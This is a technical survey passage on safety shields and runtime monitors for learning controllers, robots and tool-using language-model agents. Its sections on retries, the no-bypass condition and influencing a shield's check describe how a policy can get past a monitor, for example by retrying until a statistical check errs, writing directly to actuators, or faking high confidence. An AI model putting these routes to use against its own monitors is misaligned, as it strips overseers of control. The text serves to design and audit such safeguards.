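The designer models a pedestrian or another vehicle as an opponent in a game. The shield permits an action only if every possible reply by the opponent leads to a remaining state. When events are random, the designer can use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The program can then calculate an action's risk, which is the chance of eventually reaching a bad state if the system takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

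Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide software that calculates these risks and uses them to restrict the policy in either of two ways. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is too risky. In states where no action meets the risk threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky ones. The system can then keep running, but its actions in those states exceed the threshold.

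Researchers compared policies trained with and without a shield in two small grid worlds, averaging five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava to reach a goal. With risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal fairly well but fell in throughout training. In the second world, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably.

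These comparisons favour the shield because the software generated its model from the grid world's own definition, so the model contained no errors. An engineer with a real robot would have to build the model and write the translation from sensor readings to the model's states. The software also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. Six variables with 100 possible values each give a trillion states. Designers can reduce the number by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, but they have to justify each omission.

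A shield that only prevents accidents may allow a robot to stand still forever. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to specifications that require progress, such as returning to a charging station repeatedly. No single action violates such a requirement, because the robot could always go later. The shield therefore raises the probability of actions that make progress, and the operator can strengthen this effect when the battery is low. The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

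### Why a limit on each decision does not limit the whole run

When every action carries some risk, a shield that permits only zero-risk actions may block almost everything. Permitting a small risk per action avoids this, but the risks accumulate. If the limit is 1 per cent per action and 100 decisions each independently add that much, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each decision could add only about 0.01 per cent. If the run has no fixed length, no constant allowance above zero is small enough.

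*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) confirms that existing shields with a limit on each decision give no guarantee for the whole run. In one example, the system faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk at the end of a run and has two earlier opportunities to take an extra 10 per cent risk. Taking one brings the total risk to 19 per cent, and taking both brings it to 27.1 per cent. If the limit on total risk is 20 per cent, the second extra risk is acceptable only if the system did not take the first, so the shield has to keep track of what has already happened.

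However, Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there are systems for which no shield, even one with memory, can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof uses a limit of 50 per cent and a system that begins with the equivalent of a coin toss. After either heads or tails, the policy can choose a safe action or one that certainly leads to disaster.

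Suppose a policy acts after a fair coin toss, and its total risk of disaster must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that chooses disaster only after heads meets the limit exactly, as does one that chooses it only after tails. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore permit the disastrous action after either result. But then it also permits a policy that chooses disaster after both, which has a total risk of 100 per cent. During any one run, the shield can observe only what the policy does after the result that came up.

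A designer therefore has to choose between guaranteeing the safety limit and permitting every safe policy. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. This guarantees that the limit holds, but in their tests the shield was about as restrictive as a zero-risk shield. Between the two are "saturated" shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any additional policy. In the coin-toss example, one such shield permits the risky action only after heads.

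They approach a saturated shield step by step, starting from one that permits only the safest actions. They add choices that the policy has made in the past, and keep each addition only if the total risk stays within the limit. The program can do this offline from logs or online between runs. The following results are for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety, with a limit of 20 per cent:

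| Shield | Risk over the whole run | Policy's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on each decision | 24.0% | All |
| Built online between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built offline from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a limit on each decision had no effect here, even though the policy exceeded the overall limit. In another test, on a slippery corridor, a policy had a risk of only 12.5 per cent without a shield. The zero-risk shield still blocked 98 per cent of its choices, while the shield built offline blocked 3 per cent.

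The new shields were reasonably fast, handling at least 700 decisions per second and using less than 500 megabytes of additional memory in models with up to about 87,000 states. But they need a lot of data about the policy's behavior, and their guarantee covers only one run from the starting state. If the policy can retry after a failure, the full allowed risk applies again to each attempt. The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities being exactly right.

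### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, and designs the shield for the worst values in those intervals. All the intervals have to be right at once, so for a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the method makes each interval wide enough to be right with 99.995 per cent confidence.

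Their shield limits total risk with a budget, which starts at the risk permitted for the whole run. Each time the policy chooses an action, it must also assign a budget to every state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these budgets, under the worst-case probabilities of reaching those states, is no higher than the current budget.

For example, suppose a robot has 10 per cent of its risk budget left and chooses an action that leads to either a narrow aisle or an open hall. The estimated probability of reaching the aisle is 50 per cent, with an interval from 40 to 60. If the aisle is assigned a risk of 15 per cent and the hall 2 per cent, the worst-case average is 9.8 per cent, so the shield accepts the assignment. If the aisle is assigned 18 per cent instead, the average is exactly 10 per cent at the best estimate but 11.6 per cent in the worst case.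 A shield that used only the best estimate would accept this assignment, but the robust shield rejects it.

The chance of reaching a bad state during the run cannot exceed the starting risk budget, because a bad state requires a budget of 100 per cent and the average budget never rises. The shield also requires the budget in every other state to be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the policy always has a permitted choice.

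Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, their shield need not exclude any safe policy. This is consistent with the coin-toss result because their shield receives more information. Before the toss, a policy that would choose disaster only after heads must assign a budget of 100 per cent to heads and zero to tails. The shield can then refuse disaster if the coin lands on tails. However, the policy has to produce these budgets along with its actions, so an existing policy would need some adaptation.

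The researchers tested the method on two variants each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. Shields built from best estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met it wherever the researchers could build them. With little data, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, so no shield could be built. In other cases the policy lost much of its reward under the shield, but this loss shrank as the data grew.

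Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged their results over three random seeds. By the 3/n rule, 15 episodes without a violation would support only an upper limit of about 20 per cent on the failure rate. The experiments therefore support the claim that estimated probabilities can mislead a shield more strongly than the claim that the robust shield achieves a particular safety level. The main evidence for the second claim is the proof, which requires the samples to come from the same system that the shield will control.

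## When does a shield's guarantee hold whatever policy it wraps?

Auditing the shield instead of the policy lets a team retrain or replace the policy without a new audit. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes the shield in advance from the safety specification and an abstract model of the environment, neither of which refers to the learning agent.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) considers a shield made of a fallback controller, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail. It proves that the shield keeps the system safe under every possible policy if three conditions hold. First, the monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, whatever disturbance occurs within the model's limits. Second, whenever the fallback's own action would pass, the rule ensures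 that the executed action passes too. Third, the fallback's action passes at the start. Simplex switching and control-barrier filters are special cases.

### A certificate for one policy or for all of them

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, measured the difference in a simulated file system where an agent had to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected production directory. The agent could read, write, delete, change permissions, send data or stop. They built several shields from 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that did this task competently and never took a harmful route.

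One shield was certified only for the scripted agent. It put the risk at zero and forbade nothing, which was fine for that agent, but an adversarial controller behind the same shield caused harm with a probability of 100 per cent. Baheri and Wei's own method calculates the worst that any controller could do with the permitted actions. It also treats actions missing from the logs as uncertain, whereas a simpler estimate would treat them as harmless. The resulting shield forbade 4.2 per cent of the possible state-action combinations, and the adversarial controller could do no harm.

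One such shield was then tested, without refitting, on seven controllers: the scripted agent and six configurations of small language models. Without the shield, the controllers ended between 0 and 84.7 per cent of their episodes in an unsafe state; with it, none did in 150 episodes each. By the 3/n rule, 150 episodes can only support an upper limit of 2 per cent on each tested controller's rate of unsafe endings, so the claim about untested controllers depends on the proof. The proof requires the environment, interface, permissions, abstract states and definition of harm to stay the same. It also assumes that the file system responds to a command the same way whoever issues it.

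A guarantee that holds for every policy can greatly overstate the risk of an ordinary one. In a small grid world where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risks, one shield's certificate bounded the risk at 7.2 per cent, while the exact worst case was 0.9 per cent. An adversary choosing the worst permitted moves reached an unsafe cell in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 episodes. The rates for a competent controller and a random one both rounded to zero.

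### What happens when the policy can try again

Hsu and colleagues assume a monitor that never passes an unsafe action, but many real monitors are statistical and sometimes pass one. Wan and colleagues ask what happens to the guarantee in that case. Their paper is an unreviewed draft (version 0.5), so its results are supported only by their proofs, but the main proofs are short.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with ten blocked aisles. Its shield checks each proposed aisle with a camera and wrongly passes a blocked one 5 per cent of the time. The policy keeps proposing different aisles until the shield passes one or has rejected them all. If the errors are independent, the chance that the shield correctly rejects all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the robot has about a 40 per cent chance of driving into a blocked aisle. With 50 blocked aisles, that chance is about 92 per cent.

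This happens if the policy keeps trying, even if it isn't malicious. Planners often work this way. Some generate many candidates and carry out the best one that passes, which has the same effect as retrying.

The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If they all come from one cause, such as glare on the lens, the shield passes either all the aisles or none, and the chance stays at 5 per cent. If the errors never coincide, their chances add up. In general, k proposals with an error rate of α each give a total chance of at most kα, capped at 100 per cent.

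| Proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

An engineer who knows there are ten aisles can test each at 0.5 per cent, which keeps the total at or below 5 per cent in every column. But a stricter test refuses more aisles that are clear, and the method fails when the policy can choose from a continuous range of speeds.

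Forbidding retries would also solve the problem, but models would lose the chance to recover from a blocked action. In the file-system experiment, one of the language models tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this and allowed a retry, the model went back for the confirmation. Its success rate was 3.3 per cent without the shield and 38.7 per cent with it. The retries did not invalidate the certificate, because the shield had fixed its list of permitted actions for each state in advance and a blocked command changed nothing in the file system.

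### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose the same remedy for checks that can err. The shield works out the full set of permitted actions before it evaluates any proposal. An action is viable if carrying it out satisfies the specification and leaves the system in a recoverable state. The engineers must control the chance that the set contains any action that isn't viable.

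The robot with the 4 m/s² brakes needs 0.7 m ahead of it for another cycle at 2 m/s. Suppose its sensor reads 0.70 m, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.74 m for the true distance. The shield permits only speeds that would be safe at 0.66 m, up to about 1.93 m/s. All of these speeds are safe if the true distance is in the interval, so the chance that the shield permits an unsafe speed in that control step is at most 5 per cent, however many speeds the policy proposes.

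*SafeCommit* (2026) applies this idea to agents that act on remembered information. The agent keeps a set of possible worlds and commits only to an action that is safe in all of them, so a commitment can be unsafe only if the true world is missing from the set. If the statistical procedure wrongly excludes the true world 5 per cent of the time, and there is a further 2 per cent chance that nobody proposed it, the chance of an unsafe commitment is at most 6.9 per cent.

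A guarantee about a whole set of actions can easily turn into a weaker one about a single action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in words that, with a chosen confidence, its shield permits only safe actions, but the formula that follows gives the probability that a single permitted action is safe. Only the guarantee stated in words rules out the problem with retries.

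The intervals for the state estimate must all contain the true values at once, like those for the transition probabilities in robust shielding. With 13 independent coordinates and a 95 per cent interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals do so is only 51 per cent.

### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues' theorem has two parts. The first concerns a single step. It considers every conceivable policy, including one that knows the true state, the noise in the sensors and the shield's permitted set. The highest probability with which any of these policies can get a nonviable proposal carried out equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. The proof goes as follows:

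1. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set. If a nonviable proposal goes through, the set must have contained it, so no policy can exceed the probability of a faulty set.
2. Now take a policy that knows the true state and proposes a nonviable action from the set whenever there is one. It succeeds every time the set is faulty, so it reaches that probability exactly.

Controlling the error of the whole set is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a limit that holds for every policy. In practice it is less necessary than it may sound, because no real policy knows the noise in its own sensors. Even if a shield's set contains bad actions, the robot may never propose them. But an engineer who counts on this is relying on the policy, and has to audit it again after each change.

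The second part of the theorem covers a whole run, and it needs two more conditions. The policy must have no way round the shield, and there must be a design-time certificate. This is an offline audit showing that the specification holds throughout, provided that every proposal carried out is viable and the fallback takes over only while the shield has made no errors. Let ᾱₜ be the limit on the chance of a faulty set at step t, and η the chance that the certificate itself doesn't hold. For every policy,

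P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where T is the number of steps. If the certificate holds and no set is faulty, each step carries out either a viable action or a fallback that the certificate covers, so the system satisfies the specification. A violation therefore requires at least one of these failures, and the chance of at least one is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The errors don't have to be independent. The limit also stays the same if someone replaces the policy halfway through the run.

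These conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A nonviable action lacks a guarantee but may still be harmless, for example if the robot drives too fast towards an obstacle that then happens to move away.

If each step has a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the certificate has a residual risk of 10⁻⁴, the limit for 1,000 steps is 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴, or 0.11 per cent. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. In an hour it takes 36,000 steps, and the limit rises to about 3.6 per cent.

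Wan and colleagues avoid this growth with a confidence region for the state that holds over the whole run. Let Γ be the chance that the true state is ever outside the region, and εₜ the chance that the shield miscalculates the permitted set from the region at step t. The limit becomes

P(violation) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η.

If the shield calculates the set by a fixed procedure that always excludes every action unsafe anywhere in the region, each εₜ is zero and only Γ + η remains. With a Γ of 10⁻³ for the hour, the hourly limit is again 1.1 × 10⁻³. The hard part is establishing that Γ is so small over a run that long. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only for the state estimate and making the check itself deterministic.

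### How the policy can get round the shield

The no-bypass condition requires every action to pass through the shield. Even rare bypasses can make unsafe actions far more common than a strict shield would allow. Suppose the policy can write directly to the motors in 1 per cent of steps and chooses an unsafe speed in half of those. It then carries out unsafe actions in at least 0.5 per cent of steps, 5,000 times the 10⁻⁶ in the example above. The theorem also covers only a single shield on a single path to the actuators, so several shields on separate channels would need a new risk analysis. Language-model agents often have many channels to the outside world, which makes the no-bypass condition especially hard for them to meet.

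A policy can also bypass the shield by influencing its check. If the shield skips a slow calculation whenever the policy reports high confidence, a policy that always reports high confidence is in effect unshielded. But the policy's suggestions can safely narrow the permitted set, because removing actions from a sound set can't make it unsound.

The policy's influence can be less direct when a shield predicts how people will move. Engineers often set the shield's safety distance with conformal prediction, which measures prediction errors in recorded runs and chooses a distance that covers, say, 95 per cent of them. This method assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, but people respond to the robot, so they will behave differently if it drives differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update breaks this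 assumption. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) finds the same problem in control-barrier filters.

Both papers add a margin for the change in policy. Suppose the old safety distance was 0.4 m, and a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s of change in the robot's speed. If the new policy's speeds differ from the old ones by at most 0.2 m/s, the margin is 0.1 m and the new safety distance must be 0.5 m. This takes much less work than a new audit, but the shield's guarantee no longer holds for every policy, because somebody has to compare each new policy with the old one and justify the limit on how strongly people react.

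### When two states look the same

Even a perfectly designed shield can't respond to a difference that its sensors don't register. A laser scanner's beam can pass straight through glass, so an open doorway and a closed glass door may give the same readings. To make its delivery, the robot has to drive on through the open doorway. At the glass door it has to stop. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such pairs of states:

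ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ is the limit on the chance, at the glass door, that the permitted set contains an unsafe action.
- β is the limit on the chance, at the open doorway, that the shield refuses to let the robot drive on.
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event that the shield could observe. It is 0 if the readings have identical distributions and 1 if they distinguish the states perfectly.

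The proof uses the fact that the shield's decisions depend on its readings. At the open doorway, it permits driving on with probability at least 1 − β. Its readings at the glass door differ from those at the doorway by at most δ in probability, so it permits driving on there with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Driving on is unsafe at the glass door, so ᾱ must be at least 1 − β − δ.

If δ is 0, a shield that lets the robot through 99 per cent of open doorways also lets it drive into 99 per cent of glass doors. If the designers add a weak ultrasonic sensor that raises δ to 0.3, a shield that wrongly stops the robot at only 1 per cent of open doorways still permits at least 69 per cent of the collisions. Keeping both error rates at 1 per cent requires a δ of at least 0.98. Taking more readings helps only if the sensors respond differently to glass doors and open doorways, so repeating a scan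 through perfectly transparent glass doesn't help.

The robot can still operate safely if its designers ban it from buildings with glass doors, although their absence then becomes an assumption of the audit. The designers can instead restrict the robot to actions that are safe in both states, such as approaching slowly enough that a touch does no damage. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

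Hsu and colleagues describe a shield that handles uncertainty in this way for a robot exploring an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The shield permits an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within space its sensors have already confirmed as free, which keeps it safe whatever lies beyond that space. However, the proof holds only if the sensors never mark occupied space as free, so it would fail if the scanner missed a glass door.

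### Which audits a new policy requires

Wan and colleagues conclude that a team may retrain or replace the policy without a new safety argument as long as the state estimate, the calculation of the permitted set and the fallback stay the same. This holds even if the new policy studies the shield and retries. In practice, a change of policy often comes with other changes, and some of these do require another audit:

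| Change | Safety audit to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights for the policy, everything else the same | None |
| A policy that proposes many candidates per step | None if the shield certifies sets; the error rate if it tests proposals one at a time |
| A new camera or state estimator | The confidence region for the state |
| Heavier loads or weaker brakes | The recoverable states and the fallback |
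| A new actuator or tool | The permitted actions and the no-bypass condition |
| A larger network on the shield's own processor | The timing of the control cycle |
| A driving style to which people react differently | The predictions of how people move |

The camera row applies more often than one might expect. If the shield gets its distance estimate from the same network that chooses the speed, retraining that network also changes the shield.

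The policy also needs to be tested on how well it does its job. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not reduce performance in the long run. The shield intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible set of recoverable states. It keeps the system safe during training, whatever sequence of policies training produces, and the best policy trained with it performs as well as the best safe policy. The result holds only if such a perfect shield exists, and designers can seldom compute that set exactly.

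A shield can't make a policy competent, though. In the file-system experiment, the smallest language model, with its randomness turned off, began every episode by trying to change permissions without confirmation. The shield blocked every attempt until the episode ended, so the model caused no harm but never completed the task.

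## How can a system check that the audit's assumptions still hold?

A team that fits a new camera knows it has to repeat part of the audit, but the audit's assumptions can also fail when nobody has modified the system. For example, a distance sensor can drift, a busy processor can delay a control cycle, or somebody can push a trolley towards the robot. A runtime monitor can detect such changes only if its designers know which conditions it has to check.

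A handwritten list of conditions to check may omit one. With ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive the conditions from the model and its safety proof. The prover also shows that the offline proof applies whenever these conditions hold.

### Deriving the checks from a safety proof

Monitoring the specification alone would detect a collision only as it happens. Mitsch and Platzer explain why monitoring the invariant d ≥ v(ε − t) instead would also come too late. Once the invariant has failed, the robot may not have hit anything yet, but its controller can no longer guarantee that it won't. The monitor therefore has to detect a departure from the model while the invariant still holds.

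Take the robot that stops immediately, with a top speed of 2 m/s and a control cycle of at most 0.1 s. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The proven statement covers every run of the model: if d starts at zero or more, it stays there through any number of cycles.
2. The prover drops the repetition and considers a single cycle. The distance is d₀ at the start and d₁ at the end, the speed is v, and the cycle lasts t seconds. The prover looks for the conditions under which the model has at least one run that leads from the earlier values to the later ones.
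3. It solves the equation of motion, which gives d₁ = d₀ − vt.
4. It removes every condition that is always true. Whatever remains depends on the actual readings, so only a check during operation can settle it.

For the robot, two checks remain. The controller check accepts a speed between 0 and 2 m/s if d₀ is at least 0.2 m, and otherwise accepts only zero. The environment check requires that t is at most 0.1 s and that d₁ equals d₀ − vt.

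The monitor needs to compare only the latest two states. Each cycle starts where the previous one ended, so if every cycle fits the model, the whole run does too.

The checks are plain arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate quickly, but they can be long. In the 2014 case studies, the formulas ranged from 20 operations for checking a water tank's controller to 19,850 for a car that has to obey changing speed limits. Some of this length was redundant, and the team used outside software to simplify the formulas, then had to verify them again. The later version of ModelPlex builds shorter formulas entirely inside the theorem prover and produces a proof for each one.

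A correct formula can give the wrong answer if the computer rounds its numbers, so Mitsch and Platzer evaluate it with interval arithmetic. Engineers must also compile the formula to machine code, and they need a separate proof that this doesn't change its meaning.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that foundation models could translate requirements and counterexamples into candidate monitoring rules. Such a rule would still need a proof like ModelPlex's, because a plausible list of checks can omit an important condition.

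### The checks at work on the robot

The controller check runs before a speed reaches the motors, so it can prevent an unsafe command. The environment check needs the next reading, and the robot has already moved by then.

Suppose the robot is 0.50 m from the obstacle and the policy proposes 1.0 m/s. The controller check accepts this. After 0.1 s the distance should be 0.40 m, but the sensor reads 0.35 m. The obstacle may have approached at 0.5 m/s, the sensor may be wrong by 5 cm, or the wheels may have turned faster than they should. The check can't distinguish these causes, but in each case the run no longer fits the model, so the fallback takes over.

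A real sensor would almost never read exactly 0.40 m, so a check for exact equality would trigger the fallback in nearly every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build the expected errors into the model before they prove it safe. Their water-tank example allows for an inaccurate level gauge, a disturbed flow and a slow clock. Only deviations beyond these allowances trigger the fallback. If such deviations are frequent, they advise revising the model.

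If the robot's sensor can err by 5 cm in either direction, the difference between two readings can be off by 10 cm. The environment check then has to accept any second reading from 0.30 to 0.50 m, so the suspicious reading of 0.35 m passes.

This tolerance can hide real movement. An obstacle approaching at 0.5 m/s causes a discrepancy of only 5 cm per cycle, so it can pass every comparison of consecutive readings. Over three cycles the discrepancy grows to 15 cm, which is more than sensor error can explain. With imperfect sensors, the check therefore needs more than the latest two readings. Even then, it never detects a sensor that always reads 5 cm too far, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the error.

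The audit has to include a margin for sensor error. If the sensor can be off by 0.05 m, a reading of 0.25 m may mean a true distance of 0.20 m, so ensuring a true distance of at least 0.20 m requires a threshold of 0.25 m.

To allow for expected cycle times of up to 0.15 s, engineers need a threshold of 0.30 m, or 0.35 m with the sensor error added.

The timing check also depends on the robot's clock. If the clock runs 10 per cent slow, a cycle that appears to last 0.1 s really lasts 0.111 s. The check accepts the cycle, although the robot can travel 0.222 m in that time.

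### When detection comes too late

Suppose the threshold is still 0.20 m, and a 0.15 s cycle begins with the robot exactly that far from an obstacle and moving at full speed. The robot reaches the obstacle after 0.10 s, but the controller doesn't run again until 0.15 s. The environment check then correctly reports a broken assumption, but only 0.05 s after the crash. A separate timer that stops the motors after 0.1 s would solve this problem, but not the problem of an obstacle that starts moving just after a reading.

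ModelPlex deals with this by adding a prediction monitor. Before the robot carries out a command, this monitor assumes the worst deviation from the model that the engineers consider possible, and checks that the invariant would still hold throughout the next cycle. Suppose the gap can close up to 0.5 m/s faster than the model predicts. The monitor then requires

d ≥ 0.1 × (v + 0.5).

At its full speed of 2 m/s, the robot needs 0.25 m. At a distance of 0.22 m, it may still drive at up to 1.7 m/s. A check that ignored the proposed speed would always have to assume 2 m/s, so it would stop even a slowly moving robot at 0.25 m.

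If the environment check later fails, the system is still in a recoverable state when the fallback takes over, provided the deviation stayed within the assumed limit. A limit is necessary because, as Mitsch and Platzer point out, no controller can guarantee safety if the real system can depart arbitrarily far from the model between two readings. Without a limit, their monitor still detects departures at each reading, but the fallback can then only reduce the danger.

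A moving obstacle also requires a weaker specification, because it can hit a robot that has already stopped. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, use passive safety, which requires only that the robot not collide while it is moving. They verified a delivery robot's design on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s. In simulation, a monitor braked the robot whenever it observed a faster obstacle within a set radius.

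The monitor kept the robot safe in some situations that the original proof did not cover, but the robot still collided with obstacles that moved too fast. When the radius was too small, the robot also collided with obstacles that stayed within the assumed speed limit.

The robot with 4 m/s² brakes shows why the radius matters. From 2 m/s, it needs half a second and 0.5 m to stop. An obstacle approaching at 1 m/s covers another 0.5 m in that time, so the robot has to start braking at least 1.0 m away. If its monitor can measure an obstacle's speed only within 0.9 m, the robot will still be moving at about 0.3 m/s when they collide, even if it brakes as soon as the monitor detects the broken assumption.

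### Combining uncertain evidence about several assumptions

The robot's checks compare quantities that its sensors measure. Other assumptions are harder to observe, such as whether the noise in the readings stays within the range that the proof allows. A monitor can then only estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates into a single confidence that the proof still applies:

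1. They verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down a combination of them that is sufficient for safety, such as "A and B".
2. They build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and they calibrate it on recorded runs. For a well-calibrated monitor, the assumption holds in about 90 per cent of the cases where the confidence is 0.9.
3. They combine the confidences using a rule that suits the combination in step 1.

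A detector of unfamiliar inputs could be one of these monitors. However, Ruchkin and colleagues note that such a detector does not by itself show how much an unusual picture of a stop sign weakens a proof that the car will not crash.

If the proof needs both A and B, the simplest way to estimate the probability that both hold is to multiply the confidences in each. If the assumptions are independent, confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.855. If they are not, the true probability can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90, so the product is off by at most 0.045. With confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30, but the true probability can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

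Averaging is a poor substitute. The plain average of 0.95 and 0.90 is 0.925, but the chance that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.90.

Dependence is more dangerous when the proof needs only one of the assumptions to hold, for instance when at least one of two distance sensors must work. If each sensor works with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if they always fail together, for example because of fog.

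Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the combined confidence, but only for two assumptions that must both hold. The proofs require a known limit on each monitor's calibration error. They also require that the two assumptions be independent given the combined confidence, and that each monitor already contain all the relevant information about its own assumption. When the confidences are combined by multiplying them, the limit on the average error also requires that knowing the combined confidence doesn't make the individual confidences more variable.

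Under the conditions that apply to overconfidence, if the combined confidence is x, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the two calibration errors and x is larger than both. With errors of 0.05 each, a combined confidence of 0.855 guarantees a probability of only about 0.65. The same lower bound applies to the probability of safety, because the two assumptions together are enough to prove safety.

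The confidence can also be too low. If the system usually stays safe even when an assumption is broken, the monitor raises many false alarms. Limiting the error in both directions therefore also requires that broken assumptions usually lead to a real failure.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, a car with a weak engine must first back up the opposite slope to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The two assumptions were that the starting position and sensor noise lay within the verified region, and that the car moved as the model predicted on the gentler of two possible hills. The researchers collected 2,002 runs.

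In the other system, tested in 194 runs, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's current position and heading were in the verified region, and another estimated whether its recent motion fitted the model. A fin had a 33 per cent chance of jamming, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

In cases with a broken assumption, the car was safe only 18 per cent of the time and the vehicle only 6 per cent. The next table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the observed frequency of safety.

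| Source of the confidence | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the verified region | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of the motion model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

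The product was better than either monitor alone, clearly for the car but only slightly for the vehicle. Logistic regression had to learn from recordings of both monitors together, but the product needs no such recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

Even so, the product ranked about a fifth of the pairs wrongly. The team also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but for the car it remained as high as 18 percentage points at some confidence levels. One of the car's monitors had become less cautious at the highest confidences, where a mistake matters most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

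### Which mistakes a perception network may make

When a controller gets its measurements from a camera and a neural network, some of the network's estimates will be wrong, because no real network is always correct. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute which of these mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate.

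Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network that looks at a picture of an airport taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. The method leaves out the network and works on a model of the controller and the aircraft:

1. It checks that the aircraft would be safe if every estimate were correct.
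2. It then lets the estimates take any value at all and finds the sequences that end in a violation.
3. It works backwards from the violations and forbids each estimate that leads to one before the network produces another estimate.

What remains is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning that it forbids no sequence of estimates unnecessarily.

In the coarsest version, the model divides both position and heading into three ranges. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network may report this correctly, or it may wrongly report that the aircraft is off to one side but already turned back towards the line. The controller steers straight after either report, so the mistake does no harm.

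The resulting monitors are small. For the coarsest version, the model has 99 states and the monitor has seven. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301. That computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

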